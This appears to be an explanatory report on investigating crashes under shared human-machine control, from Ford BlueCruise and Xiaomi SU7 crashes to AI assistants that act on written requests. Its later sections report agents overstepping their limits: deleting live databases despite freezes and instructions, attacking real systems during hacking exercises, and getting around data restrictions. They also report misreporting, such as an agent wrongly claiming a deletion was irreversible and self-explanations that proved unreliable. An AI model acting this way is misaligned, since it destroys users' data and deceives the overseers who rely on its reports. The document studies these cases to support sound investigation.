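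In both crashes, neither the driver nor the driver-assistance system acted to prevent the collision, and the system was working as designed. NTSB still had to determine from incomplete records why the drivers did nothing.

| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag computer | Last 5 seconds of speed, pedals and steering | The same |
| Driver-monitoring computer | Last 5 seconds of gaze, and one photograph | The same |
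| BlueCruise computer | Nothing, perhaps because the crash cut its power | Last 2 seconds of detections, and road images |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | Stops 5½ minutes before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
| Gaze and alert data sent to Ford | Stops 6 seconds before | Stops 23 seconds before |
| Driver's phone | Records for one of two phones | Call records, but not the phone itself |

Because the BlueCruise computer in San Antonio saved no data, NTSB could not determine whether any sensor had detected the Honda or with how much confidence. Neither car recorded whether the cruise control's speed-limit function was on or what limit it had detected. That mattered in Philadelphia, where the car was going about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone.

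Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Yet the Philadelphia car had started an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the impact, and one of Ford's data programs had recorded the call. A manufacturer can hold data from a crash without knowing that the crash happened, so an investigator should not wait for the company to come forward.

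### What the driver-monitoring camera showed

A camera on the Mach-E's steering column tracks where the driver is looking while BlueCruise is on. The system gives an alert if the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, but a 0.2-second glance back restarts the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, look back for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, spending 96 per cent of the time looking elsewhere.

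In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver looked mostly at the central screen, in glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds, and at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Yet the system's summary for those five seconds rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, so an investigator who read only that summary would have wrongly concluded that he was paying attention.

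He told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road" but might have glanced at the screen, which was showing directions to a charging station. The only photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows one eye apparently closed and the other partly open. That could suggest drowsiness, but a single photograph can also catch a blink, and the gaze record shows his eyes moving between the screen and the road over the same few seconds.

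In Philadelphia even the detailed gaze record was misleading. The records give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Record |
|---|---|
| 86 | Hands-free mode begins |
| 26 | The system gives an alert to look at the road |
| 23 | Gaze returns to the road |
| 5 to 0 | Gaze classified as on the road throughout, with high confidence |
| 2 | A photograph shows the driver holding a dark object in front of her |
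| 1 | The forward camera photographs the Elantra about 100 feet ahead |
| 0.4 | The software registers a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 to 0 | The software requests a collision warning |

The NTSB concluded that the object was probably a phone. Investigators tested the monitoring system with a stand-in driver, who looked at a series of fixed points and held a phone upright in the line of sight to the road. The system did not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held in front of the driver. The Philadelphia driver could therefore have used her phone without triggering an alert, and her "on road" entries are consistent with her never having looked past the phone.

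The log's vehicle-type column can also mislead, because the Ford enters "moving" by default when it detects no vehicle ahead. The log shows "moving" for the readings from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, although the software was tracking nothing. Someone reading only that column might think the car had mistaken the Elantra for moving traffic.

The detection came too late to make much difference. Hard braking at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, starting 0.4 seconds before impact, would have reduced the speed by only about 7 miles per hour. The NTSB found that the collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe if she had been driving at the speed limit of 45 miles per hour.

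### How NTSB inferred overreliance

No sensor records overreliance, which is a claim about why someone stopped paying attention. In San Antonio, NTSB first looked for other explanations and found no mechanical defect, bad weather or evidence of fatigue. It then showed that the driver could have seen the Honda. The road was lit and gave a clear view for 1,300 feet, almost 12 seconds of travel at his speed. A bulb filament and police video indicated that at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on.

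The driver had time to react, was looking at a screen and had not changed his behaviour after two alerts. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, so unfamiliarity was an unlikely reason. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation display, "stemming from overreliance" on the system and disengagement from driving. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors. The Honda's driver had roughly four times the alcohol level at which Texas law presumes impairment, which may explain why he had stopped there.

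Distraction is well supported, but overreliance on BlueCruise is less certain. Drivers of ordinary cars also look at navigation screens for too long. To show that BlueCruise made this man look away more, an investigator would want to compare his glances with and without it, but the Ford's monitoring computer saves gaze data only while BlueCruise is on. Intoxication was also ruled out on the basis of a roadside evaluation, because Texas does not automatically require toxicology tests after a fatal crash. NTSB's inference is reasonable, but it depends on what drivers generally do with such systems as well as on this driver's record.

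Investigators found more possible causes in the Philadelphia crash. A hospital measured the driver's blood alcohol at 0.126 grams per decilitre about three and a half hours after the crash, above Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08, and another test found THC from cannabis. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph. NTSB attributed the crash to her impairment by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and to distraction, likely by a phone, resulting from her overreliance on and misuse of the automation. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors. The evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed, and NTSB did not assign percentages.

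The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period. Besides improving the warnings, a running total of eyes-off-road time would let investigators examine minutes of the driver's behaviour instead of five seconds.

### How long a driver needs to take over

When software hands control back late, a driver may do everything possible and still crash. Researchers measure takeover time from the warning or the appearance of a hazard to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 experiments and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and less time when the situation was urgent.

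Takeover times vary widely around the average. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who were asked to take over with no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers also don't regain full control as soon as they touch the controls. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, they took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Most of these figures come from simulators, where people know that something is likely to happen, so a surprised driver on a real road may be slower.

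An investigator can use such figures to estimate how much warning a driver needed. If the car approaches a fixed obstacle at speed v and can brake at a deceleration a, the warning has to come at least this long before the car would reach it:

t = takeover time + v / (2a)

The second term is the stopping distance, v² / (2a), divided by the speed. It shows how much extra time the braking itself requires.

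### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. Three university students died. Roadworks had closed the lane, and Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's highway assistance, was in use. The company published this timeline on 1 April:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver switches on the system, at 116 km/h |
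| 22:28:17 | The system gives a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The system warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The system warns of an obstacle and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, with the wheel 22 degrees left and the brake at 31 per cent |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree right and the brake at 38 per cent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, with a last confirmed speed of about 97 km/h |

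At 116 kilometres per hour (32.2 metres per second), an average takeover takes 2.7 seconds, and braking hard at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity adds about 2.1 seconds to the warning needed, so the driver needed about 4.8 seconds of warning to stop. Because the entries are accurate only to the second, the actual warning could have lasted from just over one second to nearly five. The driver reacted within two seconds, faster than average, but probably still could not have stopped in time. Swerving might have taken less time, but the closed lane limited where the car could go.

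The published timeline has only one entry per second, so it also leaves the steering unexplained. The driver took over in the same second that the wheel reached 22 degrees left, and the timeline can't show whether the driver's turn switched the system off or the system had begun to turn before it disengaged. Steering torque recorded ten times a second would probably show which happened. The timeline is the manufacturer's own summary and omits the sensor data. Xiaomi said separately that the car's emergency brake did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, which helps explain why an automatic stop was unlikely.

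The earlier alerts are weak evidence against the driver. A distraction alert 16 minutes before the crash and a hands-off warning nearly eight minutes before it don't show what the driver was doing when the barrier came into view. To establish that, an investigator would need a gaze record for the last ten seconds, which the car may not have kept.

### Why "system off at impact" settles little

It would be true to say that the system was off when the car hit the barrier in the Xiaomi crash, but this would omit that the system had been driving for 17 minutes and was still in control when the warning came. Drivers naturally grab the wheel or brake when they notice danger, which often switches the assistance off. The software can also disengage by itself, as Autopilot did 1.65 seconds before the *Benavides* impact. The more sudden the emergency, the more likely the log is to show a human in control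 at the end.

In the United States, NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes if a driver-assistance system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. Meeting this reporting requirement does not necessarily mean that the system caused the crash. If it handed over control cleanly 25 seconds beforehand, the driver probably had enough time to respond.

Recording only that the system was on at impact is just as incomplete. BlueCruise was on in both Ford crashes, but the San Antonio driver had almost 12 seconds in which he could have seen the Honda and braked. An investigator learns more by finding the last moment when the driver and the software could each have avoided the crash, then checking who had control at that moment and what they could detect. For the SU7, on the assumptions above, a driver with an average takeover time needed to start responding about 4.8 seconds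 before the car would have reached the barrier. If the published timeline is accurate, the software was still driving then and had not warned of the obstacle.

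## Investigating AI assistants that act on written requests

When an AI assistant edits files, sends messages or operates accounts, investigators can usually read exactly what the person typed, whereas after a car crash they have to infer the driver's commands from pedal and torque readings. The typed request can still have several meanings, and the assistant has to fill in whatever it leaves open.

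In a fuller version of the shared-drive example, an office manager types "clear the old drafts off the shared drive". The assistant deletes 212 files, including the only copy of a signed contract that someone had saved as "Hartley draft 3". The manager says he meant superseded versions. The firm's IT administrator points out that the manager asked for the deletion and then approved it.

### From request to effect

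An assistant's trace needs an entry for every link between the request and the effect.

| Link | In the example | What the trace must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Clear the old drafts off the shared drive" | The exact text, attachments and earlier messages |
| Standing instructions | The administrator's rule never to delete client records | The full text as the model received it |
| Retrieved context | A note on the drive saying that drafts untouched for 90 days can go | Everything the model read, and where it came from |
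| Interpretation | "Old drafts" means files with "draft" in the name, unopened for 90 days | The model's written reasoning, if the product produces any |
| Plan | Search, list, delete, empty the bin | The plan and every revision |
| Tool calls | A search, then a delete command with 212 file names | The exact commands, results and error messages |
| Approval | "Delete 212 files from Shared?", clicked after two seconds | The text on the screen, the time of the click and any "always allow" setting |
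| Effect | The contract is gone | The state of the drive before and after |

Standing instructions are text that a developer or employer places ahead of every request, often where the user can't see it. Retrieved context is whatever the assistant reads while it works, such as documents, web pages and search results. People other than the user write much of this material, so it can steer the assistant away from what the user wants, either by accident or because an attacker planted it. If the trace omitted the note about 90 days, an investigator might conclude that the model made up the rule.

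The trace needs the product version and settings as well as the model version, because the model's name doesn't fully identify the system that acted. Claude, Anthropic's AI model family, normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can use its reasons for an edit or tool call in later steps. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to make its coding product cheaper and faster to use, and the change dropped that earlier reasoning.

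Short requests leave most of the plan to the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes giving Claude a screenshot of a stray scrollbar and asking it to look for the cause in the outside code his project relied on. He walked away and came back to find it opening browser windows on his computer, which he had not asked it to do. Nothing went wrong, and the windows served his goal. If they had damaged something, the damage would have come from an act he had not requested, even though he wanted the fault found.

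### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's coding agent. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

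SFist (2025) reported that, besides the freeze, Lemkin had given a standing direction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." These instructions were clear, so an ambiguous request is a poor explanation for the deletion.

A better question is whether the agent had permission. The freeze did not technically prevent the agent from changing the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and acknowledged a problem with changes during freezes. The company's fixes included separating databases, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Lemkin says he gave no approval, and the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) files the case under "unauthorized destructive commands".

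Lemkin's own conduct also affects his share of responsibility. In the post announcing the deletion, he mentioned that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", so he had reason to expect another breach and could have denied the agent access to the live data. But he had told the agent to change nothing, and leaving the data accessible did not amount to consent.

The agent's inference is the least certain part of the case. The agent said it had "panicked", but nobody can verify that claim. It also told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, which was wrong and easy to check. Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out, and Masad said a one-click restore existed. Lemkin's question may also have shaped the agent's answer. According to Tom's Hardware, he had asked whether it deleted the database "without permission during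 a code and action freeze".

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

When someone asks a language model why it did something, the model generates new text from the conversation so far and the wording of the question. The answer may be a plausible explanation that fits the log rather than a report of what caused the action.

In 2026, a configuration error connected Claude models to the real internet during several hacking exercises, and they broke into real systems. Their instructions had said they had no internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Claude's developer, Anthropic, concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own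 statements.

For the second analysis, investigators stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers, and in 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. They also showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly made that judgement about only around 1 per cent during the incident.

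Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it wrote afterwards, because neither the outcome nor the investigator's question could have influenced it. It is still incomplete, since models don't write down everything that affects their output. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, on the grounds that researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a reason to read them first, but an investigator should test any explanation drawn from them by running the task again.

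### Rerunning the task

A replay of a prosthetic hand's decoder should give the same output every time. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions, and an investigator has to run it many times and count the results. The procedure has five steps:

1. Establish what the person asked for and what they and their organisation permitted, using only text that existed before the assistant acted.
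2. Find the first step in the trace that departs from this.
3. Check that the surrounding software worked.
4. Restore a copy of the files and accounts as they stood, and run the same model version many times from just before that step.
5. Change the wording, the context and the permissions, one at a time, and repeat the runs.

An assistant often departs from what the user meant well before it does any damage. In the example, the assistant deleted the contract at the end, but it had already departed from what the manager meant when it searched for every old file with "draft" in its name. Reruns that start after that search would test only whether the model deletes files from a list it has already made.

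The third step is there because a correct action can look wrong in a faulty environment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a broken software component and mismatched permissions. It recommends differential testing, in which the investigator repeats the same action while changing only the agent or its environment, and checks whether the action still fails.

Suppose the investigator counts a run as harmful if the assistant issues a delete command that includes the contract. Twenty runs of each version give these results:

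| Version | Harmful runs |
|---|---|
| Original request | 14 of 20 |
| "Old drafts" becomes "drafts that a later final version has replaced" | 1 of 20 |
| The note about 90 days removed | 9 of 20 |
| Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | 14 of 20, but nothing is lost for good |
| Added instruction to ask if a request has two likely meanings | 2 of 20 |

The 14 harmful runs show that the deletion was not a fluke. With only 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. For the clarified request, the plausible range is from almost zero to 25 per cent. If the wording made no difference, a gap as large as 14 to 1 would appear by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests, so the ambiguous phrase almost certainly contributed.

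The effect of the note is much less certain. A drop from 14 to 9 could easily be random variation, and the investigator would need about 60 runs of each version to have a good chance of confirming a difference of that size. Changing the permissions did not alter the model's interpretation, but it would have prevented the permanent loss.

### Who should have resolved the ambiguity

The reruns show that the phrase was ambiguous to this model on this drive, but not that the manager wrote carelessly, because whoever wrote the clearer version already knew about the contract. In a fairer test, people who don't know the outcome would write several clarifications. The investigator could also show the original request to twenty of the manager's colleagues. If nearly all of them take it to mean superseded versions, the request was clear enough for people and the model's interpretation was unusual.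 If they disagree, a human assistant might also have misunderstood the request.

The manager could have removed the ambiguity by being more specific, the administrator by writing a better note about old drafts, and the developer by designing the assistant to ask. The last row of the table shows that asking was feasible, since one added instruction cut the harmful runs to two. This result doesn't settle whether the developer should have included the instruction. An assistant that asks about every vague phrase is tiresome to use, so the investigator should also count how often the instruction produces needless questions on ordinary tasks. The case for asking is stronger when the possible harm is more serious and permanent.

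The instructions for the hacking exercises, for example, did not state which systems the models could attack. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues to the transcript that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic called the attack reckless despite the gap in the instructions, because the model almost never questioned its assumption.

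A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases from testing and the company's own use of Claude, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around data restrictions. In most cases, the model could not finish its task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It thought clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some cases, but noted that people give assistants ambiguous tasks every day.

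### What reruns can get wrong

A model's earlier actions in a session affect what it does next. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. The model stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. An investigator who adds a clarification to a rerun should therefore put it where the user would have written it, because the same clarification will seem more effective if it is inserted just before the harmful action.

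The logged run may also have been unusual. In another exercise, an internal research model ended its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so the log alone would have made it seem much more cautious than it was.

Reruns can also show that a stated belief did not drive an action. Investigators edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, making it more obvious that the systems were real. This raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that they were real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs with or without the edit. It abandoned its original route only after a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet.

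In all these tests, another model simulated the outside systems' replies whenever a rerun went beyond the next action, so the reruns may have differed from the real event in ways that affected the result. Reruns of an office assistant may have the same problem if the copied drive lacks the original's dates or access rights. If the provider has withdrawn the model version, the investigator can test only its successor and should state this in the report.

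### The Kiro dispute

In mid-December 2025, an interruption in one region hit a system that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use to track their costs. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that it lasted 13 hours (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Four people familiar with the matter told the paper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

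Amazon disputed this. A spokesperson blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the staff member involved had broader permissions than expected.

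The two accounts are compatible, because the newspaper's sources describe the agent's inference and Amazon describes the agent's permissions. Correct access controls would presumably have blocked the deletion, and the extra access would have done no harm if the agent had chosen a less drastic plan.

Amazon also argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replied that a person could have, but didn't. To compare the risks, Amazon could give Kiro the same task 50 times on a copy of the system, give it to a number of engineers, and count how often each chose to delete everything. If Kiro did so in 20 runs and none of the engineers did, Amazon's argument would understate the risk of using Kiro.

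The public record is weakest on approval, because the published accounts don't establish whether anyone saw the proposed deletion before it happened. Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. After the deletion, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that it considered one person's authority insufficient. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

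"User error" is also vague about which user. The person who set the access controls may not be the person who gave Kiro the task. Amazon used a similar phrase later in 2026 about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's "user error" in that incident spread further than it should have. An investigator should instead name the step that went wrong and the role of the person who took it.

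### Newer cases

In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to destroy three months of customer data at PocketOS, a small software company. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool, Cursor, and the model it was using, Claude Opus. Many readers blamed him, as the title of Baba Aissa's (2026) article reflects: *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic product. The mistake matters because one company supplied the model and another supplied the tool that gave it access to files and commands, so each controlled a different part of the system.

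| | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Change nothing, and show proposals first | Not public | A routine task in a test environment, by Crane's account |
| Inference | Unknown, apart from "panicked" | That deleting and recreating the environment was best | That deleting a storage volume would fix a login problem |
| Permission | Could change the live database | Broader than expected | An access token with far wider powers than the task needed |
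| Approval | None, according to Lemkin | Normally required, but not known to have been given | None, according to Crane |

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The title quotes the model's message: "The database is destroyed. It's my fault." Like "panicked", this is a confession, and it leaves out that the developer had given the agent unlimited rights. Backups recovered only some of the data. To test the inference, an investigator could rerun the task with the two databases clearly labelled. If the error disappeared, the original labelling would be part of the cause.

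Permission is also the main issue in a case where an unsupervised agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television series weeks before its release. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

A model may interpret a request correctly, but the tool it uses may affect more than the user intended. SC Media UK reported a possible example in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a folder entry that points to another location on the computer. If a delete command follows the junction, it also removes the files at that location, even if the agent chose the right folder. An investigator could run the same command on two copies of the disk, one with the junctions and one without, to tell whether the agent chose the wrong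 folder or the tool mishandled the junctions.

### Approvals as evidence

In the shared-drive example, the administrator's strongest point is that the manager clicked "approve". How much that click proves depends on what the prompt showed and how people usually treat such prompts.

People often pay little attention to permission requests and security warnings. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3 per cent of those surveyed answered all three questions about what the permissions meant correctly. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33 per cent of Firefox's. The gap suggests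 that a prompt's design affects how seriously people take it, although the two browsers have different users.

Those studies predate AI agents, whose users may see dozens of prompts an hour. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding assistant, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the proposed actions were probably fine, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the assistant act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Anthropic argues against relying only on permission prompts and recommends fixed limits on what an agent can reach, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude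 Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

An investigator can estimate how strongly an approval indicates that the user wanted the action. Suppose the manager seldom reads the prompts closely, so he approves 98 per cent of the actions he wants and 70 per cent of those he doesn't. If the other evidence makes it equally likely that he did or didn't want a given deletion, his approval raises the probability that he did from 50 to only 58 per cent. If he approved only 10 per cent of unwanted actions, his approval would raise it to about 91 per cent. His past approvals and rejections give a rough estimate of how often he approves unwanted actions, and a test on copied files, with some plainly wrong actions mixed in, would give a better one.

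The time a user takes before clicking can also help investigators judge whether they read the prompt. Most adults read about four words a second, so someone who approves a 60-word prompt in under a second has not read it. But the manager's prompt contained only "Delete 212 files from Shared?", and two seconds was enough to read that. He may have read it all, but he had no way of knowing that the contract was among the files. His click is therefore good evidence that he agreed to delete 212 files, but almost no evidence that he agreed to lose the contract.

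If he had chosen "always allow" a week earlier, the trace would show no click for this deletion. The setting would count as advance permission, and the investigator would need to find out what he was doing when he chose it and how the product described it.

### Automatic failure attribution

Traces can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried using language models to find the faulty step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. They defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, and chose the earliest if there were several.

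Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs, about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled those by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then tried giving a model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2 per cent.

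Results have improved since then. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that traces how later steps depend on earlier ones. On teams of agents assembled by an algorithm, its best configuration found the right agent in 68 per cent of cases and the right step in 46 per cent. On a system designed by people, it scored 73 and 29.1 per cent. When it missed the exact step, it was usually close, so it is useful for deciding where to start reading. But it can't support a finding by itself, because it picked the wrong step in about seven in ten cases on the human-designed system.

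Some of the apparent skill may come from the benchmarks, because errors tend to occur at certain points in a log and a rule that looks only at position can score fairly well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, against such rules on Who&When. The model found the right step in 21.4 per cent of the algorithm-assembled cases, compared with 15.9 per cent for the position rule. In the other cases, the model scored 13.8 per cent and the rule 12.1 per cent. Both differences could be due to chance. Larger models may well do better, but their scores should also be compared with those of position rules.

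A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids the experts' uncertainty by creating the failures. Its designers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which gave them 12,326 cases with a known cause, according to *ReCast* (2026). But inserted errors can leave traces, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found surface cues in Who&When Pro that help to reveal the answer. In a different benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1. It did better on the inserted errors but worse on the natural ones, which are the kind an accident investigator needs to find.

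These benchmarks also omit much of what people dispute in shared-control cases. An answer in Who&When must identify the AI agent that failed and the step at which it failed, so "the request was ambiguous" and "the administrator granted too much access" are not possible answers. If an investigator gave the shared-drive trace to a tool built for this task, the tool would have to name a step by the assistant, however badly the manager had worded his request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also notes that an agent is sometimes the wrong place to look for the cause, and recommends storing an automated verdict separately from the one a person signs.

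## Moving from cause to responsibility

The wheelchair hit the visitor in the corridor because it averaged two safe steering commands and drove straight ahead. Knowing the cause doesn't settle whether the man owes her an apology or the manufacturer owes her money. *Seeing Responsibility* (2014) explains that causing a harm is usually necessary for moral and legal responsibility, but not enough. It also matters whether the person intended the harm, knew of the danger or should have known.

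If the manufacturer's own tests had produced the same collision, the manufacturer could have foreseen this one and chose to keep the blending rule anyway. If a technician had warned the man that the chair could cancel his steering, he had more reason to keep his distance from people. But he can hardly be blamed for failing to supervise the chair if he had no time to act. At 1.5 metres per second, a chair that stops turning two metres from someone leaves its user 1.3 seconds to notice and let go of the stick. A brochure promising that the chair avoids people also gives him a reason to rely on it. Causal responsibility scores leave all this out, so scores of one half each don't mean that the man and the manufacturer are equally to blame.

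### What different inquiries need to know

| Inquiry | What it needs to know | How sure it has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Safety board | What probably caused the accident, and what would prevent another | No fixed standard |
| Criminal court | Whether this person committed the offence, with the state of mind it requires | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Civil court | Whether a defendant's fault or defective product caused the harm, and what compensation is due | More likely than not |
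| Manufacturer | Whether it could happen again, and what to change | A credible risk is enough to act on |

Suppose the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a man meant to hit someone with his prosthetic arm. A civil court could hold him liable for intentional assault, while a criminal court should acquit him of that charge. The manufacturer can't ignore the remaining 30 per cent chance that its arm struck someone without his intending it.

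Safety investigators and courts answer different questions, as well as applying different standards. A safety board can list a pedal slip as a cause without deciding whether the driver was reckless, but prosecutors must prove recklessness on the Katy manslaughter charge. US law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual findings.

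### Four views of one punch

In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu imagine a man called Bob who controls a robotic arm by vividly imagining the movement he wants. During a heated argument, the arm punches Alex in the head, and Bob says he didn't mean it. Few people would believe him if he had used an ordinary arm. With the robotic arm, he may have meant to punch Alex, or he may have pictured a punch without wanting to throw it, or the decoder may have misread some other brain signal as a command.

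Some philosophers think nobody may deserve the blame in such a case. Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, called this a responsibility gap in 2004. Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, explain that one could arise here because the user and the computer share control, the user can't follow how the algorithm classifies brain signals, and the classification is only probable. Bergeron and colleagues add that in young patients, whose frontal lobes are still developing, it may be hard to tell intended harm from a decoding error.

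The argument for a responsibility gap is strongest when the evidence is complete. Suppose the arm punches Alex and breaks Alex's jaw. Perfect logs show that Bob pictured the punch for an instant, as angry people do, and that the decoder, which had retrained itself that week, treated the picture as a command. Bob didn't choose to punch anyone and had no warning that the arm might. The engineers worked carefully and could not have predicted what the decoder would learn from him. Nobody did anything wrong, and blaming the decoder makes no sense.

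*Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) goes further and argues that behaviour produced through current interfaces doesn't meet the conditions for intentional physical action. This conclusion is hard to accept when Bob wants to hit Alex, knows how to make the arm do it, and succeeds.

Wolkenstein and colleagues also suggest treating the decoder's uncertainty as a safety problem, since a decoder classifies a signal more accurately when it takes longer. If Bob's arm reacts within a twentieth of a second, somebody decided to accept more false punches in return for speed. They can be responsible for that decision even if nobody could have predicted this particular punch.

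*Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces* (2024) argues that we can judge Bob as we would someone using any other complex tool, without first knowing whether the interface decoded him correctly. This view is appealing because Bob can be culpable even if the decoder misread him, for example if he knows that the arm lashes out when he is angry and leaves it on while he squares up to Alex. Nor does correct decoding make him culpable, since the decoder might have perfectly recognised a punch that he pictured against his will. Correct decoding is still evidence of what he meant, so an investigator should test for it, but the result doesn't settle whether he was careless.

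Rainey and colleagues agree that most action through a brain interface resembles the use of a complicated tool, but they would often blame the user less, because responsibility depends on control and on being able to foresee the outcome, and an interface reduces both. Someone with an ordinary arm can imagine throwing a ball without throwing it, because the throw takes a further decision. Nobody knows how to identify that decision reliably in brain signals, so a device may act on the imagined throw alone, even when its user is skilled.

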